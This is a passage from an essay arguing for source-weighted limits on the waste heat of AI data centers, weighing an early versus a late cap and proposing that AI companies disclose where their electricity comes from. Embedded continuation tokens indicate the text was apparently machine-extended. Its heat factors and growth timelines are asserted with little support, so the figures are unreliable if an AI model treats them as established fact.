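The soundest rule would multiply each operator's power use by a factor for its source and cap the result. The factor would be about 3 for nuclear, 1 for desert solar and nearly 0 for wind. Satellites could also have a factor, based on the share of their heat that reaches Earth. To settle the solar factor, regulators would need better measurements of how much solar farms darken the ground.

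It is not obvious why such a rule should single out AI, since a watt of heat from a steel mill warms the planet as much as a watt from a chip. Under a cap on all added heat, AI would have to compete with other uses of energy. The cap would also have to be international, because a company could otherwise move its data centers across a border and warm the planet just as much.

### Early or late

The main argument for setting a limit early is that it is easiest to agree on before it restricts anyone. Suppose governments waited until AI's heat reached 1% of the one-degree budget, or 6 terawatts. That heat would eventually warm Earth by 0.01 degrees, too little to distinguish from natural variation. At 1.8x growth a year, AI would use up the rest of the budget in less than eight years. By then much of the economy might depend on those computers, and the companies that owned them would be very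 hard to regulate.

Setting a limit is not enough, though. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues proposed a limit of 1 watt per square meter on the heating from human activity. That heating is now three times the proposed limit and still rising.

One argument against a heat limit is that it may never matter, because shortages of chips or money would probably slow AI while it was still using well under 1% of the heat budget. Any figure chosen now would also be unreliable, because climate feedbacks are so uncertain. A campaign against AI's heat could distract from its carbon emissions, which do more harm today and which governments already know how to regulate.

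The objections make a binding cap premature, but they don't apply to measuring AI's heat. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* reports a call for AI companies to disclose their emissions and resource use. If they also reported how much electricity they drew from each source, regulators could calculate the added heat at almost no extra cost. Governments could then agree in advance on a cap that would take effect when AI's heat reached 6 terawatts, which would happen around the end of 2035 at 1.8x growth.
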